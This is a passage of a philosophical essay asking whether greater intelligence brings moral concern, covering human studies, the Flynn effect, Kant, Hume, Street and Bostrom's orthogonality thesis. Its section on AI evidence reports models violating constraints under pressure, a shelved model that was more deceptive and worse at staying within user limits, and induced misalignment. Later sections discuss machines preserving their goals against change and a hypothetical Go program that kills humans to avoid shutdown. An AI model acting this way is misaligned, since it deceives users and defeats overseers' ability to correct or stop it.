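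An agent with w = 0 does no good at any level of ability. However, the model leaves out harm done as a by-product, so such an agent isn't necessarily safe. A factory owner who doesn't care about the people downstream may poison their river because that is the cheapest way to dump waste, and a more capable owner may do more harm by building a bigger factory.

The model can produce correlations as large as those in the human studies. If a is the standard deviation of ability divided by its average, and c is the same ratio for concern, the correlation between ability and good done is a / √(a² + c² + a²c²). With a = 0.2 and c = 0.96, this is 0.2, about the same as the correlation between ability and giving in Sweden. If concern follows a bell curve, about 15% of people wish others harm, and greater ability makes their conduct worse. A correlation of 0.2 is therefore no evidence that intelligence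 makes people care more.

The assumption of independence fits the zero correlation between intelligence and agreeableness. It fits less well with the 0.26 correlation between intelligence and compassion, though that figure is less certain.

The model can include self-interest as a second reason to do good, s, which makes the good done A × (w + s). If s is also independent of ability, the covariance becomes (E[w] + E[s]) × Var(A). This can be positive even if nobody cares about anyone else, as long as helping others usually benefits the helper. Private die rolls and unpublicised donations suggest that self-interest isn't the only reason humans do good. But for a reasoner that has nothing to gain or fear from others, s is zero, and whether it does good depends on w.

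### Whether intelligence makes callous people more harmful

If intelligence helps people get whatever they want, callous people should do more harm the more intelligent they are. González Moraga, Garcia and colleagues looked for this pattern among 269 men aged 18 to 25 in Swedish prisons (*Facets of Psychopathy, Intelligence, and Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors in Young Violent Offenders*, 2019). Psychologists gave the men an intelligence test, scored them on the Psychopathy Checklist and rated how often they had been aggressive or antisocial since adolescence.

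Intelligence strengthened the link between psychopathic traits and aggression for only one of the four groups of traits, the interpersonal ones such as charm and manipulation. The statistical model for that group explained less than 3% of the variance in aggression, and most of the men had an interpersonal score of zero. The result may also be due to chance, since four independent tests have a 19% chance of producing at least one false positive at the usual threshold. Intelligence showed no sign of strengthening the link for lack of remorse and empathy, the traits closest to a low w.

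Other research on young offenders is also inconsistent. *Psychopathy Scores Predict Recidivism in High-risk Youth* cites one study in which high IQ and high psychopathic traits together raised the risk of reoffending, and several in which IQ did not have this effect.

These results are only weak evidence against the model, because they measure harms like starting a fight, which takes little ability and can lead to prison. The total amount fraudsters take from their victims would be a better measure. The workplace study described earlier comes closer to this, since it found that manipulative people mistreated others more if they knew more about managing emotions.

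### If insight changes concern above the human range

Some philosophers expect a sufficiently good reasoner to discover reasons to care about others and to be moved by them. A second model represents this possibility. Concern stays at its starting level, w₀, until ability reaches a threshold, T, and then rises:

w = w₀ when A ≤ T

w = w₀ + k(A − T) when A > T

Suppose an average human has an ability of 1, the most able human has an ability of 2, the threshold is also 2, and k is 0.5. The table shows the good done by agents with different starting levels of concern. All the numbers are invented.

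| Starting concern | Ability 1, both models | Ability 2, both models | Ability 10, concern fixed | Ability 10, concern rises above the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 10 | 50 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | −10 | 30 |

The two models make the same predictions for every human, so testing those predictions on humans could not show which model is better, however large the study. At an ability of 10, their predictions differ on whether an agent that began with no concern for others will do nothing for them or a great deal, and on whether one that began by wishing them harm will harm or help them.

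The threshold model places the change just where the data end, which is suspicious. But thresholds do occur in mental development. Most children begin to pass the false-belief test with the doll and the marble between the ages of three and five, which would be hard to predict from observing only three-year-olds. However, these children gain an understanding of other minds, which they can use to deceive, rather than a new motive.

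In a more natural version, concern rises gradually with ability at all levels. Human data can test this, and the zero correlation between intelligence and agreeableness counts against any sizeable effect. That correlation can't rule out a tiny effect, which might add up over a very large increase in ability.

The same freedom also allows k to be −0.5 instead of 0.5. The model still fits every human, but an agent with a starting concern of 1 and an ability of 10 now does 30 units of harm. Such an agent might conclude that its concern for others was an accident of its history and discard it. The fixed-concern model is simpler than either alternative, which is some reason to prefer it, but simplicity is weak evidence so far outside the data. Choosing between the models requires either evidence about reasoners beyond the human range or an argument about how reasons motivate.

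### Rising test scores and falling violence

History might offer such evidence, because average test scores have risen substantially over time. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites two large meta-analyses that put the rise at about three IQ points per decade during the past century. Psychologists call this rise the Flynn effect, after the researcher James Flynn. By today's standards, the average person of 1910 would have an IQ of about 70.

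Violence has also declined, over a much longer period. European homicide rates fell from about 40 per 100,000 people a year in the fourteenth century to 1.3 at the end of the twentieth. In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker suggested that better reasoning was part of the cause, and called the idea a "moral Flynn effect". If he is right, raising a whole population's reasoning ability improves its conduct, and a further rise might improve it more.

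Pinker called the idea "not crazy", but Michael Shermer, the publisher of Skeptic magazine, thinks the effect is real. In Reason's *Are We Becoming Morally Smarter?*, he argues that morality depends on abstract thought, since following the Golden Rule means imagining oneself in another person's position. A century ago, the psychologist Alexander Luria told illiterate Russian peasants that bears are white wherever there is always snow, and asked what colour bears were at the North Pole. They replied that they had only seen brown ones. Shermer thinks that people who learn to class dogs and rabbits as mammals also become better at classing people of different races as human.

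Shermer also cites comparisons between countries by the psychologist Heiner Rindermann. Countries' test scores and school achievement from 1960 to 1972 predicted their democracy and rule of law in 1991 to 2003, even after adjustment for earlier prosperity. The scores came first, so it is less likely that democracy produced them. But countries with good schools in the 1960s probably also had more effective governments, which could explain both the scores and the later democracy and rule of law.

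On the Swedish estimates, a rise in IQ from 70 to 100 would cut a man's risk of a violent conviction from 20% to 5.5%, or from 12% to 5.5% when brothers are compared. The rise in test scores would matter a great deal if it were a rise in general intelligence and if intelligence caused the difference in convictions. Pinker accepts that it was not a rise in general intelligence. The gains were concentrated in abstract tasks, such as saying what two things have in common, while vocabulary and arithmetic improved much less. *Wait, Where's the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?* cites a warning from Dworak and colleagues that higher scores don't make younger generations smarter in practice. *Increasing IQ Test Scores and Decreasing g* (Andrzejewski, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024) found that scores in Austria rose between 2005 and 2018 while the correlations between different tests weakened. So the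 change over time is not the same as the difference between a less and a more intelligent person today.

The timing fits poorly too. Most of the fall in European homicide came before the twentieth century. Flynn and William Dickens suggest that reasoning may have begun to improve with the industrial revolution, but homicide had already fallen a long way by then. In the United States, the homicide rate roughly doubled between the early 1960s and 1980 while test scores kept rising. Courts, policing, wealth and schooling also changed over these centuries, and we can't separate their effects because we have only one history to study.

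The recent fall in scores in some countries could provide a better test, because violence should then rise if reasoning had been holding it down. *The secular trend of intelligence test scores* cites evidence of declines in 13 countries. But the declines, like the gains, may not reflect real changes in reasoning ability. According to *Cognitive Testing Practices for Basic Military Training in the Nordic Countries*, scores in several Nordic countries rose until about the 1990s and then stagnated or fell, and a recent Norwegian study attributes such changes partly to the tests themselves.

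Critics also dispute how much violence has declined. Bourke (2019), in *Rise and Rise of Sexual Violence*, objects that the American crime survey Pinker used omits sexual assaults in prison, and that his figures on sexual violence come only from Britain and the United States. The National Interest's *Pinker the Prophet* questions whether such different declines should be grouped together, since humanitarian progress within a country need not make it more peaceful towards others. Self-control in individuals also doesn't necessarily carry over to groups. These objections don't refute the long fall in homicide, but they weaken the claim that a single cause, such as better reasoning, explains a general decline in violence.

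Even if Pinker is right about humans, his explanation may not apply to a fully capable reasoner. He argues that reason leads to non-violence provided that reasoners care about their own well-being and live among others who can affect it and understand their arguments. A person who asks others not to hurt him then has to offer reasons that also count against his hurting them. An agent that nobody could hurt would not need to ask. His argument therefore gives reason to expect better conduct from better reasoners only if they remain vulnerable to each other.

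### Whether people expect intelligent machines to be moral

Many people nevertheless seem to expect greater intelligence to come with greater morality. Myers and Everett (2026), in *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?*, examined this in nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, mainly from Britain. In some, participants read about a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI whose intelligence was either very low or extremely high. In others, they rated Tom or OmegaAI before and after reading that a breakthrough had raised his or its intelligence from very low to superhuman. Participants rated both Tom and OmegaAI as more moral when described as more intelligent.

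A more intelligent machine could well be better at working out what people consider wrong, so Myers and Everett separated moral competence from moral motivation. They defined competence as knowing moral norms, predicting the effects of actions and explaining why those actions were right or wrong, and motivation as wanting to avoid harm, help others and be fair. They also told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they were.

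After the breakthrough, competence ratings rose by about 2.4 points on a seven-point scale for both Tom and OmegaAI. Motivation ratings rose by about 0.8 points for Tom and 1.75 for OmegaAI. Participants therefore inferred more about OmegaAI's motives than about Tom's, although OmegaAI has none of the human background that might connect intelligence with good conduct. In the last study, which asked directly how much the breakthrough would change each trait, participants expected motivation to rise about equally for both. They also expected both to become more trustworthy and more dangerous.

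People who answer the same questions twice may guess that the researchers expect a change, but the studies in which each person read only one description found the same pattern. The descriptions were short and hypothetical, though, and some participants may have assumed that the makers of an advanced AI would also have made it behave well. The results show that people make the inference easily, but they don't show that it is wrong. For humans, it roughly matches the weak correlations in the evidence. For machines, Myers and Everett warn that it could lead people to trust a system because it is capable, and to see less need for the safety work that makes it behave well.

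### Evidence from AI systems

Existing AI systems can't yet show which of the two models is right. Takemoto (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*, compared 75 versions of language models with human answers to dilemmas about self-driving cars, and found that a tenfold increase in size brought a system's preferences about 21% closer to the human average. That result concerns judgement, and the evidence on conduct is mixed. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) put systems under pressure to meet performance targets and found that size had opposite effects in two families of systems. In one family, the larger system acted unsafely and the smaller one safely in 12.5% of cases. In the other, the larger system was safe and the smaller one unsafe in 16.2% of cases, with the reverse in only 1.2%. In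 September 2026, OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests. The system had become better at complex tasks but worse at staying within the limits users set, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, and Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that it also behaved more deceptively than its predecessor. But developers shape conduct by training as well as by making systems more capable. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026), researchers made the same systems harmful with one round of extra training and largely harmless again with another. Good conduct in a capable system may therefore come from its training rather than from insight. Bad conduct doesn't refute the threshold model,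 because these systems still make reasoning errors and may be well below any level at which insight would change their goals.

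## Philosophical arguments on whether reason alone leads to moral action

Philosophers have tried to establish by argument what a reasoner that made no mistakes would want, which neither differences among humans nor today's AI systems can show. Their arguments start from what reasoning is and what it can do to a person's goals.

### Moral truth, moral knowledge and moral motivation

The view that reason leads to moral action usually combines three claims: that there are moral truths, such as that torturing someone for fun is wrong whatever anyone thinks; that a perfect reasoner would find them; and that knowing them would move the reasoner to act. Someone can accept the first two and reject the third, because knowledge doesn't always motivate. For example, there is a true number of grains of sand on a beach, and a patient enough reasoner could count them, but knowing the total wouldn't motivate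 it to do anything.

Moral internalism, in its simple form, is the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right is at least a little motivated to do it. Externalists think the motivation comes from something else, such as a wish to be good or a fear of blame. Philosophers also use "internalism" for reasons internalism, which ties a person's reasons for acting to their desires. Manne (2011) defends this second view in *Not by Reasons Alone*. Someone can hold it and still deny that moral judgements always motivate.

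| Are there moral truths? | Would a perfect reasoner know them? | Would knowing them move it? | How it would act |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | – | – | According to the goals it started with, kind or cruel |
| Yes | No | – | According to the goals it started with |
| Yes | Yes | No | Morally only if its other goals happen to favour it |
| Yes | Yes | Yes, but weakly | Morally unless a stronger goal gets in the way |
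| Yes | Yes | Yes, decisively | Morally |

Simple internalism reaches only the fourth row, because a weak motive can lose to a strong one. Someone who is 70% confident of each "yes", given the ones before it, should be only about 34% confident that all three answers are yes (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7). The other 66% includes cases where reasoners act well because they started with kind goals.

Philosophers disagree about whether moral truths exist and about how much would follow if they did. In *Moral Anti-Exceptionalism*, Williamson (2021) thinks the objections to moral realism, the view that such truths exist, are much weaker than usually supposed. But *Comments on Williamson Good as Usual* (2026) replies that realists have wanted more than realism in Williamson's sense, namely moral properties that somehow settle what to do. Suppose another community uses "good" for whatever makes its members strong.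 Sharon Street argued in 2006 that no standard independent of everyone's attitudes determines whose use of the word is better. If she is right, a perfect reasoner could know every truth about what is good in both senses and still have to decide which kind of good to pursue.

### Hume on reason and desire

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), Hume argued that reason can't produce a motive by itself. He thought reasoning either works out relations between ideas, as in mathematics, or discovers causes and effects. Arithmetic alone doesn't motivate anyone; a merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to know what he owes. Knowledge of causes motivates people only if they care about the effects. Someone who learns that a mushroom is poisonous will avoid eating it if he wants to live, but may pick it if he wants to poison a rival.

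Hume also argued that a desire can't in itself be contrary to reason. Only something false can be contrary to reason, and a desire can't be false because it doesn't describe the world. He accepted that a desire can be called unreasonable if it rests on a false belief, as when someone wants to drink a glass of petrol that they take for gin, or if it leads someone to choose means that won't work, but not otherwise. Hume concluded that it isn't contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of one's finger.

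Hume believed that most people have some sympathy for others. He also thought they often mistake calm desires, such as kindness to children, for reason, because these desires cause little emotional disturbance. A woman who thinks coolly and then helps her neighbour may say that reason moved her when kindness did. Hume can therefore explain why clear-thinking humans often behave well, but his explanation gives no grounds for expecting the same of a clear thinker without sympathy.

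The best reply is that people who act always want something, but the desire doesn't always come before the reasoning. Thomas Nagel made this case in *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970). A healthy man of thirty realises that he will need money when he is old, and starts to save. He may now want to save because he has recognised a reason to, much as someone believes a conclusion because they have understood the proof. If reasoning can create a desire to protect one's future self, perhaps it can create a desire to protect other people.

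Christine Korsgaard, an American philosopher who defends a Kantian view, argued in 1986 that Hume had assumed what he needed to prove. If reasoning only finds means to ends, it can't set the ends themselves. But if people can also reason correctly about ends, a person whom such reasoning fails to move may simply be irrational. Her objection exposes a gap in Hume's argument, but it doesn't show that reasoning about ends exists.

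Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, turns Hume's point into a dilemma about learning a new final goal, meaning one that a person pursues for its own sake. Anyone who changes a final goal for a reason must be using some standard, and meeting that standard was then their real final goal all along. Without a reason, the change is arbitrary and they have learned nothing. Yet people seem to learn new final goals. Ebenezer Scrooge, for example, comes to value company over money, and readers think he is better for it.

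Even if Scrooge always wanted to be happy and has just found a better way, "happiness" is so vague that he first has to work out what it consists of. Petersen argues that there is no sharp line between doing that and finding means to a fixed end. Scrooge's standard is coherence, the degree to which his goals and beliefs support one another. Coherence can guide reasoning without itself being a goal. It rules out some sets of goals, such as wanting a thing both to exist and not to exist, but it is less clear whether it rules out cruel ones.

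### The coherent Caligula

The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants to maximise suffering and whose beliefs and plans fit together perfectly. Street discussed this case in *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), along with other "ideally coherent eccentrics", such as a man who cares above all about counting blades of grass. She argues that such a Caligula is possible, that he makes no mistake about facts, logic or the means to his ends, and that what a person has reason to do depends on what follows from their own values together with the facts. She concludes that Caligula has good reason to torture people, and that others can hate him and lock him up but can't point to an error in his reasoning.

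A moral realist will reject the last premise and say that Caligula is missing a truth about suffering. Street asks how we could know that we aren't missing it ourselves. If the moral truth doesn't depend on anyone's attitudes, then we, Caligula and the grass-counter are like people holding different lottery tickets, and ours probably isn't the winner. *Moral Lottery* (2011) answers that lottery tickets have equal odds because we know how the draw works. Nothing similar requires us to give every possible morality equal odds, and we may reasonably be far more confident that agony is bad than that counting grass is what matters.

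That is a fair defence of our right to think Caligula mistaken, but it wouldn't change his mind, because he can be just as confident in his own outlook.

A bolder reply is that such a Caligula could not exist. Some philosophers argue that to understand a victim's suffering fully, he would have to represent it as it feels, and that being averse to suffering is part of what it feels like. A person who enjoys the burn of a chilli, for example, isn't really suffering from it. They conclude that nobody can fully grasp another person's suffering and be glad of it for its own sake.

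Even if this is right, Caligula can be good at torture without that kind of understanding, because he only needs to predict what will hurt his victims and what they will do to avoid it. The argument would show that he lacks a certain kind of insight, but a more capable planner might lack it too.

### Whether a goal can be irrational in itself

Hume claimed that reason can't fault a desire. The British philosopher Derek Parfit proposed a counterexample in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). He imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any that will fall on a future Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. He has no false beliefs, but Parfit thinks his preference is plainly irrational.

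Street replied that the case looks different once we fill in the details. In her example, which Petersen recounts, Hortense's indifference to pain on future Tuesdays ends when Tuesday arrives. Hortense books painful surgery for Tuesdays to save a little on anaesthetic. She knows that on the day she will be horrified and cancel, so she may have to hire thugs to drag her there. This is harder because her Tuesday self will know about the plan. Hortense is in conflict with herself, so her problem may be incoherence rather than the content of any one desire.

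If the indifference lasts through Tuesday itself, the man's choice seems quite sensible, because pain on Tuesdays hardly makes him suffer. Street calls this man Indy and compares him to a Buddhist monk who can detach himself from pain.

*Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that Indy isn't the man Parfit described, because pain feels different to him on Tuesdays. It proposes a cleaner test, in which Indy chooses whether a machine will give him intense suffering on Tuesday, while making him believe that it is Wednesday, or moderate suffering on Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he does care about suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he seems as irrational as ever.

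Most people will probably share that intuition. But the man's fault is that he treats one day differently from the rest and can't say why it matters. To find the same fault in Caligula or a selfish person, one has to show that the distinction between oneself and other people is as arbitrary as the one between Tuesday and Wednesday. Several arguments that reason leads to morality try to show this.

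### Kant and Korsgaard on being an agent

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant tried to derive morality from what it is to act on reasons. Animals respond to impulses, but a rational agent acts on principles and can ask whether they are good ones. If the agent is free, Kant argued, its basic principle can't come from a desire it happens to have. All that remains is the general form of a law, so the agent must act only on principles it could will everyone to follow. A man who borrows money on a false promise to repay it fails this test. If everyone did the same, nobody would believe such promises, and his plan would fail.

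Korsgaard developed a more personal version in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). People can step back from their impulses and ask whether to act on them, so they need reasons to act. They get these reasons from identities they value, such as being a mother or a citizen. A person could give up any one of these identities, but she needs some identity only because she is a reflective being who must have reasons. By treating her reasons as worth acting on, she already values her own humanity, meaning her capacity to choose for reasons. Korsgaard concludes that she must value it in other people too.

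The last step in Korsgaard's argument, from valuing your own humanity to valuing everyone else's, is the hardest to defend. She argues that reasons, like the meanings of words, can't be private, so a victim who asks a tormentor to stop gives him a reason to stop. In response, Gibbard introduced a coherent Caligula, who can value his own power to choose while regarding everyone else's as a toy.

David Enoch, a philosopher then at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, made a different objection, which grants Korsgaard almost everything. In *Shmagency revisited* (2011), he uses "constitutivism" for views that base the authority of norms on standards or aims that are part of what action and agency are. In chess, for example, nobody counts as playing unless they are trying to checkmate the opponent. But if the building is about to collapse, the players have no reason to make the best chess move,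 because they have no reason to go on playing.

In *Agency, shmagency* (2006), Enoch applied the same thought to agency. Imagine a "shmagent", a being very like an agent but without whatever feature commits agents to morality. A shmagent can accept that agents have these commitments and still ask why it should be an agent. The constitutivist needs a further reason to answer this, and facts about agency can't supply it.

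Some constitutivists reply that agency, unlike chess, isn't optional. Korsgaard calls agency "our plight", since even deciding not to act is a decision. In *The Shmagency Question*, Silverstein (2015) sides with the constitutivists but rejects this reply. He argues that people escape agency every time they fall asleep. They can't deliberately stop being agents without first acting, but he also can't leave his office without first doing something in it, and that doesn't make the office inescapable.

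Silverstein prefers to answer that asking for a reason to act is already practical reasoning, so only an agent can ask for one. *Doing Away with the “Shmagency” Objection to Constitutivism* argues that agents can have reasons that come from their agency even if they have no further reason to be agents. Leffler considers the standard reply that the shmagent defeats itself, but still thinks the objection is a significant problem.

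This dispute is about whether moral norms have authority over a shmagent, and it matters less for predicting what a shmagent would do. A being that never asks for reasons in Korsgaard's sense might still plan, build and persuade extremely well. Even if she is right about agents, we would still need to know whether something very good at achieving its goals must be an agent of that kind.

### Smith on what fully rational people would want

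In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith defended a modest form of internalism, in which a person who judges an act right is either motivated to do it or irrational. This allows for someone too depressed to bring themselves to do what they think is right. A fully capable reasoner is never irrational, so on this view they would always have some motivation to do what they judge right.

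Smith supports internalism with an example. During an election, a friend convinces a voter that voting for a different party is the right thing to do. If the voter is a good person, they also become inclined to vote for that party. An externalist has to explain this change by saying that the voter has a standing desire to do whatever is right. Smith thinks this gets good people wrong, because they care directly about their friends, their children and fairness, and not only about doing right. But his example covers only good people, and a voter with no wish to be good might change their opinion and still stay at home. Psychopathic offenders who can identify wrongs may be like this, if their moral judgements are genuine.

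Smith also has to explain what makes a moral judgement true. For him, an act is right if all fully rational people would want it done in those circumstances. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones. They also deliberate well, which includes making their desires more coherent. A woman who wants to help her sister, her cousin and the man next door may find that a general desire to help people makes sense of all three desires. Smith thinks everyone's desires would converge if they became more coherent in this way.

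Smith's evidence for convergence is that moral argument has already produced a good deal of agreement, for example about slavery. But wars, laws and economic change also helped end slavery, and the people who came to agree already had similar desires. Caligula could also make his desires more unified by moving from hating his rivals to hating everybody. Smith accepts that convergence isn't guaranteed, and that without it there would be no moral facts of the kind he describes.

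His theory therefore implies that a fully capable reasoner would be concerned for others if all fully rational agents would converge on that concern. But whether they would converge is close to the question we started with, and calling the shared desires "right" doesn't make convergence any more likely.

### Singer's escalator and the problem of evolution

The philosopher Peter Singer gave a more historical argument in *The Expanding Circle* (1981). Humans evolved to care about relatives and about people who return favours. Once they could talk, they had to justify their conduct to the rest of the group. Appeals to self-interest didn't persuade others, so they had to give reasons that would apply to anyone in the same position. But someone who accepts such reasons within the group will struggle to explain why they don't apply to outsiders. Singer compares reasoning to an escalator because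 it can take people further than they intended to go.

People who reason well can still fail to act on impartial principles. A politician can appeal to such principles in public and ignore them in private. An egoist can be consistent by saying that everyone should look after themselves. A reasoner that never has to justify itself to anyone may never adopt an impartial view at all. Singer relied partly on people's discomfort with inconsistency, which is a fact about human psychology. In *Practical Ethics*, he accepted that no answer to the question "Why act morally?" would give everyone overwhelming reasons to do so.

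Singer later became more confident that there are objective moral truths. In a 2012 article, *The Objectivity of Ethics and the Unity of Practical Reason*, he and the Polish philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek responded to Street's argument that natural selection shaped our values by favouring whatever helped our ancestors to reproduce. Street had argued that if moral truths are independent of our attitudes, it would be a remarkable coincidence for evolution to have led us to them. Someone who believes that parents should put their own children first, for example, would probably believe it whether or not it was true.

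De Lazari-Radek and Singer accept that this undermines many moral intuitions, but not universal benevolence, the principle that each person's good matters as much as anyone else's. Natural selection should not have favoured giving a stranger's child the same weight as one's own, so it can't easily explain why careful thinkers in different traditions have arrived at the principle. They think reason explains it better. Humans evolved the ability to reason because it helped them survive, but it also lets them do advanced mathematics, which had no such use.

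Henry Sidgwick, a nineteenth-century English philosopher, found it equally self-evident that people should promote everyone's good and that they should promote their own, but he couldn't show which should take priority when the two conflict. De Lazari-Radek and Singer reply that evolution easily explains the pull of self-interest, so we should put less trust in the intuition that people should promote their own good. If they are right, reason favours promoting everyone's good when the two conflict.

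Guy Kahane, a philosopher at Oxford, objected in 2014 that universal benevolence is empty without some view of what is good for people. The obvious view is that pain is bad and pleasure is good, and evolution explains very well why we believe that. If the evolutionary argument undermines that belief, the principle requires us to weigh everyone's good equally without specifying what that good is. Universal benevolence may also have grown out of kindness to relatives, extended by religion, trade or education. If so, we can explain it without assuming that people grasped a moral truth through reason.

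If de Lazari-Radek and Singer are right, a perfect reasoner would know that a stranger's good matters as much as its own. Whether it would act on that knowledge depends on whether moral internalism is true, which the argument from evolution doesn't address.

### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

Some philosophers have asked the same question about machines. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) proposed the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He described the two as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". For example, a superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on a beach.

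Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. His main argument is that a search for the best plan can serve any goal. A chess program that looks for winning moves could use much the same search to look for losing ones. He allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may not be able to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that badly wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long.

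Bostrom's orthogonality thesis would follow fairly directly if Hume were right that beliefs can't motivate by themselves, but Bostrom argues that it could be true even if Hume was wrong. An agent might have another desire strong enough to override any motive its moral beliefs supplied. It might become extremely intelligent without ever forming those beliefs. Or it might work so differently from a human that it has nothing we would call a belief or a desire. Bostrom also grants that some moral facts may motivate anyone who fully understands them. The thesis could still hold, because an excellent planner might lack the ability to understand them fully.

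Bostrom also gives a reason to expect an intelligent agent to keep its goals. A machine that wants paperclips can foresee that there will be fewer paperclips if it stops wanting them, so it has a reason to prevent the change. He mentions exceptions, such as an agent that already wants to become more compassionate, or one that changes its goals so that others will trust it. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) developed the second possibility and argued that competing intelligent machines might change their goals to bargain better. Intelligence would then affect final goals, though not necessarily for the better, since a reputation for carrying out threats also helps in bargaining.

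The orthogonality thesis is about what is possible and leaves open what is likely. It would still be true if every intelligent machine people built turned out kind. Bostrom notes that the thesis doesn't imply that it would be easy in practice to give a machine any particular goal. He thinks we can make some predictions about a machine from what its designers intended, or from the human brain it copied.

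*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* argues that discussions of AI often move from the claim that a highly intelligent machine need not be good to the claim that it probably won't be, and so exaggerate the chance of hostile machines. The first claim is enough to refute the view that a sufficiently intelligent machine must be good, but supporting the second requires evidence about how people will build the machine.

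### What kind of intelligence the machine has

In 2010 the Australian philosopher David Chalmers published *The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis*, on machines that design ever more intelligent successors. He argued that what to expect from such machines depends partly on the old dispute between Kant and Hume. If Kant is right, more rational machines should also be more moral, whereas if Hume is right, they could have any values. Chalmers granted that a superintelligence could be good only at achieving the goals it was given.

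Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, also accept that, but think a common argument about the danger of AI depends on an ambiguity in the word "intelligence". The first premise is that humans may build a superintelligent machine and lose control of it, which seems to require general intelligence like ours, only greater. The second is that any level of intelligence can be combined with any goal, which is plausible for instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given goal. If "intelligence" changes its meaning between the premises, the conclusion doesn't follow.

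Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier, who looks for good ways to carry out his orders, with a general, who has to keep asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. They argue that a machine dangerous enough to escape human control would have to think like the general. Their example is a vastly improved Go program that realises it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. They ask why it would never also think that some things matter more than winning at Go, since humans think such things and sometimes change their goals as a result.

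A supporter of the orthogonality thesis can accept that the machine might consider this idea, understand why humans believe it and still try to win, just as a casino owner can explain how gambling ruins families and still open another casino. Bostrom claims only that such a combination is possible, which is consistent with most intelligent agents reflecting on their goals. Humans usually revise a goal because of something else they care about, so their experience is weak evidence about a machine that cares only about one goal.

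Müller and Cannon consider this reply, which they call moral insight without moral motivation, and answer that its defenders need to show it is possible. Several traditions in ethics hold that really knowing what is right brings a motive to do it, so the dispute over the word "intelligence" depends on whether this view, moral internalism, is correct. Müller and Cannon also point out that a moral machine might not suit us, since they see some merit in the view that human extinction would be ethically best, perhaps without harm to any human.

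Petersen is more hopeful, because he thinks nobody could fully program a complex goal in advance. Even "make as many paperclips as possible" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. The machine would have to work out the details by making its goals and beliefs cohere, which is a form of reasoning about ends. He argues that a machine reasoning this way would also see that there are no sharp lines between one agent's goals and another's, and might therefore take ours into account. But a machine could decide that staples don't count without caring any more about people. The lack of a sharp line also doesn't mean that there is no difference, just as noon differs from midnight even though there is no exact moment when day becomes night.

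### When the definition decides the answer

Some disagreement about whether intelligence leads to goodness is about what the word "intelligence" means. Suppose one person defines it as skill at achieving goals, and another as that skill plus good judgement about which goals are worth having. The first would call the coherent Caligula extremely intelligent and cruel, while the second would say that anyone so cruel can't be truly intelligent, even though they agree about everything Caligula will do.

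Under the broader definition, a perfectly intelligent agent always has good ends, but only because an agent with bad ends does not qualify as perfectly intelligent. Defining strength to include kindness would likewise make all strong people kind, without changing how people who can lift heavy things behave. The definition therefore does not settle the practical question of whether a being that became steadily better at prediction and planning would also acquire good judgement about ends.

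The narrow definition can cause the same problem in the opposite direction. If intelligence means only the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, it is unsurprising that it can go with any goal. *Bostrom on Superintelligence 1* (2014) argues that people tend to expect wisdom and benevolence from intelligent agents, but that nothing guarantees either if intelligence is skill at reasoning about means. The narrow definition still leaves open whether an agent would abandon some goals as it learned more about the world and itself.

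The idea of a fully capable reasoner is ambiguous in a similar way. Such a reasoner overlooks no relevant consideration, but "overlooks" has two possible meanings. Caligula knows more about his victims' pain than anyone else does, and counts it in favour of what he is doing. If overlooking pain includes failing to count it as a reason to stop, he isn't a fully capable reasoner, but then such a reasoner cares about pain by definition. If it means only failing to notice pain, he may be one, and someone who thinks reason leads to morality still has to explain why noticing the pain would make him want it to end.
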